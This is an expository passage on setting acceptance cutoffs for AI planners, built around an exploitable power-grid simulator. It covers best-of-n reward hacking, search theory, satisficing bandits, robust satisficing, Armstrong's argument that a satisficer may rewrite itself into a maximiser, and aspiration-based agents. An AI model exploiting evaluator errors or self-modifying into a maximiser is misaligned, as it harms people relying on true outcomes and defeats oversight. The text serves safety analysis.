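Khalaf and colleagues measure success by average true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure it by win rate instead. Win rate is the chance that the selected answer is truly better than a random answer from the base model, with a tie counting as half a win. They argue that win rate suits language models because people usually compare two answers and rarely give either one a meaningful number.

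They measure the evaluator's error in the same way. The pairwise error $\varepsilon$ is roughly the share of random pairs of answers that the evaluator puts in the wrong order. Their main theorem bounds how far best-of-$n$ falls short of any other policy $\pi^*$ in win rate. Up to a constant, the shortfall is at most

$$n\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon) + \mathcal{E}_{M}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad M = \frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

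The first term is the loss from hacking, and it grows with $n$. The second term is the part of $\pi^*$'s probability that exceeds $M$ times the base model's, so it covers good answers that the base model produces too rarely for $n$ draws to find. It shrinks as $n$ grows. Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound for every method that can only sample from the base model and query the evaluator. With the best choice of $n$, best-of-$n$ comes within a logarithmic factor of that bound.

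Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-$n$ suboptimal for expected reward. The two results are compatible because a rare, very bad answer can greatly lower the average reward, but it counts as only one loss in a win rate, however bad it is.

The dispatch planner shows how large the difference can be. Exploits are one proposal in a thousand, so the simulator puts 99.8 percent of random pairs in the right order. The table compares four settings of $n$:

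| $n$ | Win rate against a random proposal | Expected true value, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | 6.6 |
| 10 | 90% | 5.3 |
| 31 | 94% | −11 |
| 100 | 90% | −73 |

Operators who tuned $n$ for win rate would choose $n = 31$. Their plans would beat a random proposal 94 percent of the time, but they would lose about 210,000 dollars a week on average. Win rate is a reasonable measure when one bad answer is about as bad as another. If the true value can take only two levels, win rate and expected reward agree up to a constant factor. Expected value is the better measure for the grid's operators because a blackout costs far more than a slightly expensive schedule.

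Hacking is still possible under win rate, so Sriraman and Block propose a percentile cutoff. Their method draws $N$ answers, keeps the top $N/M$ by score and returns one of those at random. Drawing more answers makes the estimate of the cutoff more accurate without making selection stricter, and the bound no longer gets worse as $N$ grows. If the dispatch planner draws 1,000 schedules and picks at random from the top 100, it returns an exploit about 1 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for best-of-1,000. Someone still has to choose $M$, and the best value depends on the evaluator's error.

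### A threshold that depends on the prompt

A bar can also be applied earlier, in the reward that steers a language model while it writes. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move before the other acts. The leader chooses a reward $r(y)$ between 0 and $B$ for each response $y$. The follower is the language model, which maximises its expected reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the base model. Its best reply is to multiply each response's base probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescale the results to sum to 1.

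The leader wants to maximise the user's average utility, and needn't pass on the user's utilities as the reward. If the leader raises the reward for one response, that response becomes more likely at the expense of all the others. This helps if its utility is above the current average and hurts if it is below. The leader should therefore give the full reward $B$ to every response above the average and nothing to every response below it. The optimal reward is a threshold, and the threshold $m^*$ equals the average utility that the model then delivers. (The best cutoff in the dispatch example, where both numbers are 9, satisfies the same condition.)

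Wang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a political question. The base model gives a left-leaning answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With $\beta = 1$ and the user's values as the rewards, the neutral answer's share rises to only 23 percent, and the average utility is 1.23. If the rewards are instead 0 and 3, the neutral answer's share rises to 69 percent, and the average utility is 1.69.

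To find the threshold, Wang and colleagues define

$$F(m) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{base}}\big[w(y)\,(u(y) - m)\big],$$

where $u(y)$ is the user's utility and the weight $w(y)$ is $e^{B/\beta}$ for responses with utility at least $m$ and 1 for the rest. $F$ falls steadily as $m$ rises and crosses zero at $m^*$, so bisection can find the crossing. In the political example with $B = 3$, $F(1.5)$ is positive, so the threshold is higher. $F(1.75)$ is negative, so it is lower. $F(1.625)$ is positive again, and a few more halvings give 1.69. In practice they estimate $F$ from a handful of sampled responses, usually ten.

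The threshold depends on the prompt and the base model because the expectation depends on both. If the base model gave the neutral answer half the time, the threshold would be 1.95 instead of 1.69, even though the user's values hadn't changed. A single fixed threshold would be too lenient for some prompts and too strict for others.

The proof assumes the user's utilities are known, so the theorem doesn't account for errors in the score. As $B/\beta$ grows, the optimal threshold rises towards the utility of the best response. Only the cap $B$ keeps the model close to its base and away from exploits, and Wang and colleagues choose it by experiment.

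They tested the idea with two existing ways of steering a model word by word. ARGS asks a reward model to score each candidate for the next token (a word or part of one), while Controlled Decoding trains a separate network to predict the final reward. The prompts came from two public collections, HH-RLHF and SHP. The average rewards were:

| Prompts and model | Steering method | No steering | Original reward | Threshold-shaped reward |
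|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B | ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B | Controlled Decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| SHP, Qwen3-8B | ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| SHP, Qwen3-8B | Controlled Decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama3-8B | ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| SHP, Llama3-8B | ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 |

(Controlled Decoding didn't improve Llama even with the original reward, so they left it out.)

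The improvement over the original reward is consistent but modest, from 0.10 to 0.32 points. Part of it comes from the choice of threshold. On SHP with Qwen, the calculated threshold gave 3.40 with ARGS and 3.37 with Controlled Decoding, while a threshold at the average reward of the sampled responses gave 3.30 and 3.18.

The results in the table come from a softened threshold, where the reward rises smoothly around $m^*$. Wang and colleagues found the hard threshold too sensitive, because a small change in score could flip the reward from zero to $B$. The hard threshold worked well with a small cap, but with a large one it pulled the model too far from its base and performance fell. The final decision on a plan still needs a hard threshold, because the operators either run a schedule or don't.

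The same reward model steered the responses and scored them, so the gains could have come from reward hacking. Wang and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4 to compare responses to 300 prompts in each setting. On average, GPT-4 rated the threshold-shaped response at least as good as the original method's about 67 percent of the time. That figure includes ties, so the original method won outright about a third of the time.

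In a separate test, Wang and colleagues increased the strength of the original reward in ARGS. The average reward rose, but the share of responses that GPT-4 rated at least as good as unsteered ones fell below 40 percent. Capping the reward for each token at 2 prevented this drop but gave a lower average reward.

They also steered with one reward model and scored with another. The threshold still outperformed the original reward in all three pairings, by 0.20, 0.31 and 0.06 points. The smallest gain came from two reward models that ranked 40 percent of response pairs in opposite orders. Those two models picked the same best response out of ten on only 20 percent of prompts, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. A plan may therefore rank at the top for one evaluator largely because of that evaluator's quirks.

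Adapting the acceptance level to the context can also save computation. Rejection sampling accepts each candidate with a probability that depends on its predicted reward, measured against a reference level. If that level is the highest reward possible in any context, nearly every candidate is rejected in contexts where only modest rewards are available. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate level for each stage of a partly generated output. The method matched best-of-$n$ with a seventh of the model queries in a two-dimensional toy problem, and needed 20 to 40 percent fewer queries with a language model.

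### From text answers to plans in the world

These experiments mostly used scores from other models as the true values. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model, Khalaf and colleagues used AlpacaRM, and Wang and colleagues used reward models and GPT-4. If the proxy and the model used to check it both score some bad outputs too highly, such as confident nonsense, the experiment counts the shared error as success, whereas a real outcome such as a power cut doesn't depend on any model's score.

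The harm done by failures also differs. A bad summary of a Reddit post gets a low score, and nothing in these data sets corresponds to a schedule worth −1,000 points. The best bar depends on how harmful exploits are as well as how common they are, so the operators can't use the values of $n$ at which text experiments peak to set their own bar.

Calibration is also much easier for text. Khalaf and colleagues had gold scores for 12,600 answers to each prompt. To get true values for just 1,000 random schedules, the operators would have to run one a week for about 19 years. If any of the schedules were an exploit, running it would black out the city. There is a 37 percent chance that none would be, and HedgeTune would then find no peak and recommend raising $n$ indefinitely.

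## How is a fixed utility cutoff chosen, and what does it guarantee?

A fixed cutoff guarantees that every plan the operators accept has a proxy score of at least $c$, and that they accept nothing if no proposal reaches $c$. This holds for any planner and any distribution of proposals, because the operators compare each plan's score with $c$ directly. A best-of-$n$ planner, by contrast, always returns the best of its $n$ schedules, even in a week when all of them are terrible.

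A minimum score implies a minimum true value only if the operators can limit the evaluator's error. If no accepted plan's score exceeds its true value by more than $\eta$, every accepted plan has a true value of at least $c - \eta$. In the dispatch example, an exploit plan scores 60 and has a true value of −1,000, so $\eta$ is 1,060. A cutoff of 9 then guarantees only that the week will be no worse than −1,051.

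### The scale behind the number

The rule "accept any plan with a utility of at least 50" has no meaning until someone fixes the utility scale. Utility in decision theory has no natural zero or unit, whereas a cutoff of 500,000 dollars is easy to interpret because people know what a dollar is. If $U$ represents someone's preferences, so does $aU + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, because both rank every option and every gamble in the same order. Temperature scales can differ in the same way. For example, 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature.

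The dispatch example has already changed scale once, from dollars saved on the budget to points above the status quo. On the points scale, the original cutoff of $500,000 becomes (500,000 − 200,000)/20,000 = 15 points.

The three kinds of cutoff differ in how much they depend on the scale of the scores. Adding 10 points to every score lets more plans pass a fixed cutoff, but the same plans pass a baseline-relative cutoff because the status quo's score rises too. Doubling every score makes both a positive fixed cutoff and a positive margin over the baseline easier to meet. Neither change affects which plans pass a percentile cutoff, since it uses only the order of the scores. Dependence on scale is most serious for reward models trained on pairwise comparisons. The comparisons depend only on differences in score, so two equally accurate models may give the same answer scores of 3 and −1.

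Operators can fix the scale by assigning scores to two outcomes they understand, such as 0 for the status quo and −1,000 for a blackout. They can then interpret other scores by comparing gambles between outcomes. On this scale, a saving worth 10 points compensates for a blackout risk of about 1 percent, because $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 1000$ is roughly zero. Operators who consider that risk far too high for the saving should give blackouts a lower score before choosing a cutoff.

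### Expected value or probability of success

When a plan's outcome is uncertain, "at least 9 points" might refer to the average outcome or to the chance of reaching 9. Two gambles show how far these can diverge:

| Schedule | Expected saving | Chance of saving at least 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A: saves 200 with probability 10%, otherwise 0 | 20 | 10% |
| B: saves 9.5 with probability 99%, otherwise loses 1,000 | −0.6 | 99% |

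A meets a cutoff that requires an expected saving of 9 but fails one that requires a 95 percent chance of saving 9, while B does the reverse. Under the expected-value cutoff, one unlikely success can make up for many failures. The probability cutoff doesn't account for how bad the failures are.

A third option is to cap each outcome at 9 before averaging, so that extra savings earn no credit. A then averages 0.9 and B averages −1.1, both far below a certain saving of 9. A reader argues for such a cap in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's short AI safety post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). An agent that wants nine paperclips in expectation would accept a $10^{-100}$ chance of making $10^{101}$ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. With the cap, that gamble is worth almost nothing. Any chance of falling short pulls the capped average below 9, so the cutoff has to be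 slightly below the cap.

### A bar from the cost of searching

The classical way to calculate a cutoff comes from search theory. Suppose another schedule costs $k$ points to generate and simulate, the operators may draw as many as they like, and they want the highest expected score after paying for the search. Let $z$ be the expected net score from continuing to search. After one more draw they have paid $k$, and they can either take the new schedule or go on searching, which is again worth $z$. So $z = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, z)] - k$, which rearranges to

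$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U - z,\, 0)] = k.$$

The left side is the expected gain from one more draw when the operators already hold a schedule scoring $z$. They should accept any schedule that scores at least $z$, because searching further would, on average, cost more than it gained.

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solved a more general problem in which each alternative has its own distribution and search cost. Weitzman called the solution $z$ for each alternative its reservation price. The searcher examines the alternatives in order of reservation price, highest first, and stops once the best value found is at least as high as every remaining reservation price.

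In the dispatch example, a cost of 1.05 points per schedule, or about 21,000 dollars, gives $z = 9$, which happens to be the cutoff with the highest expected true value. A cost of 0.07 points, or about 1,400 dollars, gives $z = 23.3$. At that cutoff, accepted plans have an average true value of −67, and about half of the expected gain on the left side of the equation comes from exploit plans. Running a simulation may cost only a couple of dollars. At 2 dollars, the cutoff is 59.9, and practically every plan that clears it is an exploit.

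The fault lies in the use of scores where the theory calls for values. With the search cost added, the earlier condition for the best cutoff becomes

$$(1-e)\,\mathbb{E}[\max(V - c,\, 0)] = e\,(H + c) + k.$$

Here $e$ is again the share of exploits, $H$ the harm each one does and $V$ the true value of an ordinary schedule. The table compares the two answers:

| Cost of one more schedule | Bar calculated from scores | Bar that allows for exploits |
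|---|---|---|
| 21,000 dollars | 9 | 4.7 |
| 1,400 dollars | 23.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 dollars | 59.9 | 9.0 |

As search takes fewer resources, the bar calculated from scores approaches the highest score any plan can get. The bar that allows for exploits stops rising at 9, because beyond that point the extra exploits found outweigh the benefit of searching further. The operators can't calculate this second bar from simulations alone because they also need $e$ and $H$.

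Weitzman's rule also directs the search towards alternatives with a large upside. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, describes a case where the optimal searcher examines one alternative second even though it has a higher mean, a lower cost, a higher minimum and a lower variance than its rival. Suppose a cautious planner offers a schedule at a cost of 1 point, and it will score 10 or 14 with equal probability. An adventurous planner offers one at a cost of 2 points, and it will score 30 with probability 20 percent and 0 otherwise. The cautious planner's reservation price is 12 and the adventurous planner's is 20.

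If the operators start with the adventurous planner, they can stop whenever it scores 30. If they start with the cautious planner, even a score of 14 is too low to stop at, so they always run both planners. The expected net score is 12.8 in the first order and 12.6 in the second. But if the adventurous planner got its scores of 30 from a mistake in the simulator, operators following the rule would still try it first.

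All of this assumes that the operators know the distribution of scores before they begin. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation prices remain optimal under a large class of learning rules when the searcher has to learn about the alternatives during the search. That helps operators who are unsure how high schedules usually score, but they still can't discover that the schedules scoring 60 cause blackouts unless they also observe some true values.

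### Satisficing when the true payoffs are visible

Suppose instead that the operators have several dispatch methods, use one each week and then see how much it actually saved. This is a bandit problem, like choosing among the slot machines in Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's work. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total shortfall compared with using the best method every time.

Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, replaced the best method with a threshold $\mathcal{M}$. If method $i$ has a mean saving of $m_i$, each use adds

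$$\max(\mathcal{M} - m_i,\, 0)$$

to the regret. With a threshold of 9, a method that averages 7 adds 2 points of regret a week, while methods that average 10 and 30 add none. An agent can never be satisfied if $\mathcal{M}$ exceeds the best mean, so Reverdy and colleagues assume that it doesn't.

Their second parameter, $\delta$, is the chance of error the agent will tolerate. When $\delta$ is positive, the agent can stop exploring once it believes with probability at least $1-\delta$ that its chosen method meets the threshold. Suppose weekly savings have a standard deviation of 10 and the operators start with no opinion about a method's mean. If the method has averaged 11, they need about 68 weeks of data to be 95 percent confident that its mean is at least 9, but if it has averaged 10, they need about 271 weeks. A method only slightly better than the cutoff takes much longer to approve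 than a clearly better one.

Reverdy and colleagues also consider an agent that cares about each week's observed reward instead of the mean. For normally distributed rewards, they prove that this is equivalent to satisficing on the mean with a different threshold. With the same standard deviation of 10, a method needs a mean of 21.8 to save at least 9 points in 90 percent of weeks.

The bandit literature also has a recommendation for the threshold itself. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, define the "optimal satisfaction level" as the midpoint between the best and second-best mean rewards, where satisficing and maximising coincide. They test a rule called Risk-sensitive Satisficing, which gives option $i$ the value

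$$n_i(\bar r_i - S)$$

and always chooses the option with the highest value. Here $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has tried the option, $\bar r_i$ is its average reward so far, and $S$ is the threshold.

Suppose one slot machine has paid out on 4 of 10 plays and another on 1 of 2. With a threshold of 0.7, their values are −3 and −0.4, so the agent tries the less familiar machine. With a threshold of 0.3, their values are 1 and 0.4, so it stays with the familiar one. Under this rule, the agent explores when no option meets the threshold and otherwise prefers a well-tested option that does.

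Tamatsukuri and Takahashi derived a finite upper limit on total regret for an agent that uses the midpoint as its threshold, however long it plays. Agents with no advance knowledge of the rewards can't achieve this, because their regret must grow at least logarithmically. The derivation is not fully rigorous because it treats the number of times the agent tries each option as fixed, and they rely on simulations to support the limit.

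Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight machines whose payout rates were random numbers between 0 and 1. With the midpoint threshold, the rule had lower regret than SAT-UCB+, a competing satisficing method. With a threshold of 1, which no machine could meet, the rule never settled on a machine and its regret grew linearly.

They then let the agent lower an unattainable threshold in response to evidence. The new threshold is set above the best average so far, by a margin that shrinks as the agent becomes more confident that the other options are worse. If the best machine averages 0.6 and its only rival averages 0.5, the threshold is 0.80 after 20 plays of the rival and 0.602 after 200. In the simulations, this adjustment led to lower regret than SAT-UCB+, but the earlier limit on regret no longer applies when the threshold moves.

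The midpoint rule would be dangerous if the operators applied it to simulated scores instead of real rewards. The dispatch cutoff would then be just below the highest simulated score, and almost every plan that passed would be an exploit.

### Robust satisficing

A plan that only just reaches the cutoff in the simulator may miss it in reality. In *What Makes a Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) propose robust satisficing, in which a decision-maker decides what outcome would be good enough, then chooses the option that achieves it under the widest range of possible conditions. In their main example, a student choosing a college can't put meaningful probabilities on whether she will get along with her roommate or whether the best biology professor will leave. She asks how wrong her estimates could be before each college stopped being satisfactory.

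The method measures a plan's robustness as the largest error at which it still meets the cutoff. Suppose schedule X scores 25 points if the demand forecast is correct and loses 8 for every percent of forecast error. Schedule Y scores 15 and loses 2. If the operators need at least 9 points, X can tolerate an error of 2 percent, because $(25-9)/8 = 2$. Y can tolerate 3 percent, so they should choose Y despite its lower score. A schedule that scored exactly 9 would have no robustness, although a search that stops at the first acceptable plan would accept it.

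The cutoff can still change which plan is more robust. If the operators need 13 points, X tolerates an error of 1.5 percent and Y only 1 percent, so they should switch to X. The two are equally robust at a cutoff of about 11.7. Robustness also depends on which errors the operators consider. If they vary only the demand forecast, an exploit plan that relies on the simulator's mistake about coal units may look extremely robust.

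*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines a related form of robust satisficing from the RAND Corporation, meant for cases where nobody can say how likely each possible future is. RAND analysts run each policy through a large set of simulated futures and look for policies that do acceptably in most of them. One study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies used 1,611 combinations of assumptions.

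One of Mogensen and Thorstad's objections is that "most" may reintroduce probabilities. If an operator prefers a schedule because it is satisfactory in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures, the operator seems to be treating the futures as equally likely. They reply that the analyst could instead count probability distributions over futures and deny that any one of them is correct, but they are not sure how many people this will persuade. They set aside the version that Schwartz and colleagues use, which doesn't count futures. That version faces a similar difficulty, though, because the analyst has to decide what size of error in gas prices is comparable to a 1 percent error in demand.

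They also ask why anyone should satisfice when all the options are already known. Simon's satisficer avoids further search, but a policy analyst comparing two finished plans has no search left to avoid. A rule that permits any satisfactory plan could let the operators choose a schedule that saves 10 points in every future when another saves 12 in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that the operators can treat the cutoff as a necessary condition and reject the worse schedule on other grounds.

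Their best argument for a cutoff comes from voting theory and treats each simulated future as a voter. If each future votes only for the schedule that does best in it, schedule G might get 60 votes and schedule H 40. If the planner then adds a near-copy of G and the two split the 60 votes evenly, H wins with 40. If each future instead approves every schedule that saves at least 9 points, the copy takes no votes from G. This protection is useful because an AI planner can produce thousands of near-copies.

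The protection requires a fixed cutoff. RAND's analysts usually define a satisfactory plan by its regret, which here means how far it falls short of the best plan available in the same future. Under that definition, adding a plan can change which of the others are satisfactory. On the grid, if a rule accepted schedules within 5 points of the top score, a single exploit scoring 60 would raise the cutoff to 55 and disqualify almost every honest schedule.

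Mogensen and Thorstad add that catastrophes should be judged by an absolute standard. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it. They stop short of endorsing robust satisficing, partly because other voting methods also avoid some faults of simple plurality voting and don't need a threshold.

### Can a satisficer become a maximiser?

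A fixed cutoff sets a minimum and no maximum, and Armstrong argues that this makes a satisficer nearly as dangerous as a maximiser. Suppose an AI system can rewrite itself and wants its expected utility to reach a certain level. One way to get there is to turn itself into a maximiser of the same utility. If we ignore cases in which others punish it for being a maximiser, then

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximiser acts}] \ge \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer acts}],$$

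because a maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If a satisficer has some complicated strategy that would reach the bar, a maximiser could carry it out at least as well, and rewriting itself may be easier than working out the strategy.

The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to the satisficer, but not that the satisficer would prefer it, since a plan that far exceeds the cutoff counts no more than one that barely meets it. A commenter gave an example where the satisficer has to become a maximiser to meet its target. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected prize is $(8+9)/2 = 8.5$, which is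 below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10, and her expected prize would be exactly 9.

Another reader replied that Sally doesn't need to rewrite herself if she can choose a complete strategy before the toss and stick to it, since "refuse the first prize" meets her target. Armstrong took this as support for his view, because a satisficer that plans ahead would act like a maximiser. That is true in Sally's game because only the best strategy reaches her target of 9. If her target were 8.5, accepting the first prize would also be satisfactory, and her choice would depend on how she breaks ties.

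The dispatch planner's tie-breaking rule is the order in which it proposes plans. Suppose it could propose giving control of the grid to a program that searches for the highest simulated saving. The program would find a schedule that scores 60, so the proposal passes any cutoff up to 60. If the planner proposes this plan once in 10,000 draws and the pass rate is 5 percent, first-acceptable-plan search returns it one time in 500. The danger depends on how likely the planner is to propose such a plan, which the cutoff does not control.

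The simplest fix is to add a maximum score. If the operators accept only schedules that score between 9 and 40, they exclude every exploit in the example, and the average true value of accepted schedules rises from 9.0 to about 14.5. (Trimming the top from a percentile rule works in a similar way.) Real exploits would vary in score, however, and those between 9 and 40 would still pass.

### Aiming at a target instead of a minimum

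Jobst Heitzig and colleagues extend the idea of a maximum by designing agents that try to make their expected total equal a target or fall within an interval. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* uses such intervals, called aspiration intervals. If the target is 12 points, an agent that expects to save 12 has no reason to choose a strategy that would save 60.

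The simplest algorithm works like this:

1. For each available action, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach after taking that action.
2. It gives each action a target of its own, as close to the current target as that range allows.
3. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current one and another whose target is at or above it.
4. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target.
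5. After seeing the result, it works out the new range of possible totals and puts its new target at the same relative position as before.

Suppose the target is 12 points for the week. On Monday the planner can commit the power stations either cautiously or leanly. The expected total could then be from 0 to 10 under the cautious option, or from 8 to 30 under the lean one. The lean range contains 12, so the planner can choose the lean option with certainty. The target is 4/22, or about 18 percent, of the way up that range.

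The weather is equally likely to turn mild or cold. In mild weather the new range is 12 to 40, and in cold weather it is 4 to 20. The planner again sets its target 18 percent of the way up each range, at 17.1 in mild weather and 6.9 in cold weather. These targets still average 12. The algorithm repeats this step until the week ends, and because the average never changes, the expected total exactly equals the target. Heitzig and colleagues prove this for any feasible target, provided the world model is correct and the task has finitely many states and no loops.

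Meeting a target on average is a weak requirement. If simulated savings can range from −40 to 60, a planner could average its target of 12 by maximising savings in 52 percent of weeks and minimising them in the rest, and it would run an exploit about half the time. Heitzig and colleagues reject this approach for the same reason. Their algorithm favours intermediate actions but sometimes has to take extreme ones. If the lean option's range had been 14 to 30, the planner would have had to toss a coin between the two options, then maximise after the cautious choice to reach 10 or minimise after the lean one to stay at 14.

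An intern supervised by Heitzig tried a version based on Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward from each action by trial and error. The first design used the same setting, between 0 (minimise) and 1 (maximise), at every step. The average reward rose linearly with the setting in a bandit problem, but the relationship looked quadratic in a simple boat-racing game. A designer would therefore not know which setting would produce a particular total reward in a new environment.

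The next design took the desired total directly and updated it after each step. Early in training, the agent underestimated how much reward it could get, so it chose maximising actions at the start of each episode and overshot its target. Later in training, it learned to avoid reward towards the end of the episode to bring the average back down. An agent with a target needs accurate estimates, whereas an ordinary maximiser only needs estimates that rank the best action first.

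Subtracting the reward received so far from the target gave more stable results than the rescaling in step 5, even though subtraction can leave the agent with a target it can't reach. In a later version that trained the upper and lower limits separately, rescaling matched subtraction in the bandit problem and the boat race after a million training steps, but it still did poorly at finding the exit of an empty grid. Heitzig and colleagues then turned to planning with a world model supplied in advance.

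Their proof therefore does not solve the hardest part of the dispatch problem. If the simulator overstates a schedule's saving, the planner can expect exactly 12 points and still black out the city. The proof also does not rule out the kind of plan that worried Armstrong, in which an agent meets its own target but builds or hires another system that maximises. Heitzig and colleagues treat a rule against this as outside the scope of their work.

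## What does it take to show that a plan improves on the status quo?

A baseline-relative cutoff accepts a plan only if it scores at least $m$ points more than a named alternative, the baseline. To turn this into a guarantee about true value, the operators must choose a baseline worth beating and limit the error in the difference between the two scores. They don't need to know how good either plan is in absolute terms.

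### Choosing the baseline

The dispatch planner's operators have at least four candidates for a baseline. Suppose the planner proposes an ordinary schedule with a true value of 6 points, and the operators require an improvement of at least 5. (The status quo is worth 0, and a point is still 20,000 dollars.)

| Baseline | Value of the baseline | Improvement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing, so that no station runs | −5,000 | 5,006 | Accept |
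| Current policy: the schedule the dispatchers would otherwise run | 0 | 6 | Accept |
| Human operator: a dispatcher with an extra day to revise that schedule | 4 | 2 | Reject |
| Previous system: last year's planning software | 9 | −3 | Reject |

The same schedule passes two of the comparisons and fails the other two. Doing nothing is a sensible baseline when inaction is safe, such as when a program is deciding whether to send an email. For a power grid, this baseline is useless because even an exploit plan with a true value of −1,000 beats a week without power by 4,000 points.

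For a single decision, the relevant baseline is the best alternative the operators could use if they rejected the plan. If last year's software still runs, they lose 3 points by accepting the new schedule, however well it compares with the dispatchers' version. The human baseline is more useful for deciding whether to automate the job.

AI companies must also choose a baseline when they judge whether a new model is safe enough to release, and they have not agreed on one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models among the baselines in use. Two companies could therefore report very different increases in risk for equally dangerous models.

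### Errors that cancel

The main advantage of comparing two plans is that some errors affect both equally. For instance, if the simulator's gas price is too low, it may overstate the saving from every schedule by about the same amount, so the error mostly cancels when we subtract one saving from the other.

Suppose the errors in the two scores each have variance $s^2$, and the correlation between them is $r$. The variance of the difference is

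$$s^2 + s^2 - 2rs^2 = 2s^2(1-r).$$

With $s = 10$ and $r = 0.9$, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, compared with 10 for a single score. At $r = 0.5$, the two are equal. Below that, the difference is noisier than a single score, and its standard deviation is 14.1 points when the errors are independent.

A schedule that differs from the status quo in only a few hours will share most of its errors, but a novel one may share hardly any. The exploit plans are the extreme case, since the status quo rarely restarts a coal unit and so its score contains none of their 1,060-point error. The cancellation of shared errors helps the operators rank ordinary schedules but doesn't protect them against exploits.

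The formula is slightly different if one score is more reliable than the other. After years of running the status quo, the operators might know its value with a standard deviation of only 2 points. If the error in a new schedule's score has a standard deviation of 10, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 10.2 even if the two errors are independent, so a well-measured baseline adds very little noise.

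The operators must test both schedules under the same assumptions for their shared uncertainty to cancel. Suppose they don't know whether the week will be mild or cold. The new schedule would save 12 points in a mild week and 2 in a cold one, while the status quo would save 8 and −3. If they compare the new schedule's worst case with the status quo's best case, they get 2 against 8 and can't tell which schedule is better. If they compare the schedules in the same weather, the new one saves 4 more points in a mild week and 5 more in a cold one.

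Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, discuss a general version of this test from earlier work by Petrik and colleagues. Let $\rho(\pi, M)$ be the performance of policy $\pi$ if model $M$ is correct, let $\pi_b$ be the baseline policy, and let $\Xi$ be the set of models that fit the data well enough to be plausible. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

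$$\min_{M \in \Xi}\big(\rho(\pi, M) - \rho(\pi_b, M)\big).$$

If the result is positive, the policy beats the baseline in every plausible model. But Petrik and colleagues proved that finding the best policy by this standard is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues propose a cheaper method called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB. It starts from a fixed record of what happened under the baseline policy and produces a new policy without any further trials. The record consists of states (the situations that arose), the actions taken in them, and the results. The method has four steps:

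1. Count how often each action appears in each state.
2. Choose a threshold $N_\wedge$. Any combination of state and action with fewer than $N_\wedge$ appearances counts as uncertain.
3. For uncertain combinations, copy the baseline's probability of taking that action.
4. Give all the remaining probability in that state to whichever well-tested action looks best in a model estimated from the record, and repeat until the policy stops changing.

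Suppose the grid's record includes 200 cold Monday mornings. The dispatchers started the coal unit on 120 of them, bought imports on 60, started a gas turbine on 16 and drew on the batteries on 4. With a threshold of 20, the turbine and the batteries count as uncertain. The new policy keeps their probabilities at 8 and 2 percent and gives the other 90 percent to whichever of coal or imports did better.

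An ordinary learning method would switch entirely to the batteries if they happened to do best on those 4 mornings. SPIBB can't, because it keeps the batteries at or below their original 2 percent, however good the estimate from those 4 mornings is.

SPIBB also has a looser variant, which may reduce the probability of an uncertain action but not increase it. If the turbine looks bad on 16 mornings, the variant can drop it and give its 8 percent to a better-tested option. The proof of safety doesn't cover this variant, although the variant usually did better than the original in Laroche and colleagues' experiments.

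Laroche and colleagues give a theorem for the strict version. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy falls short of the baseline by no more than

$$\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2L}{N_\wedge}} \;-\; G, \qquad L = \log\frac{2SA}{\delta} + S\log 2.$$

The first term allows for errors in the estimated model. $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, positive or negative, and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The discount factor $\gamma$ is how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of future steps that matter for planning. The second term, $G$, is the improvement the model predicts, and it offsets the allowance for error.

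Because $N_\wedge$ is under a square root, halving the error term takes four times as many observations. Raising $N_\wedge$ strengthens the guarantee but leaves fewer actions that the new policy can change. If $N_\wedge$ exceeds every count in the record, the new policy is identical to the baseline.

### The experiments

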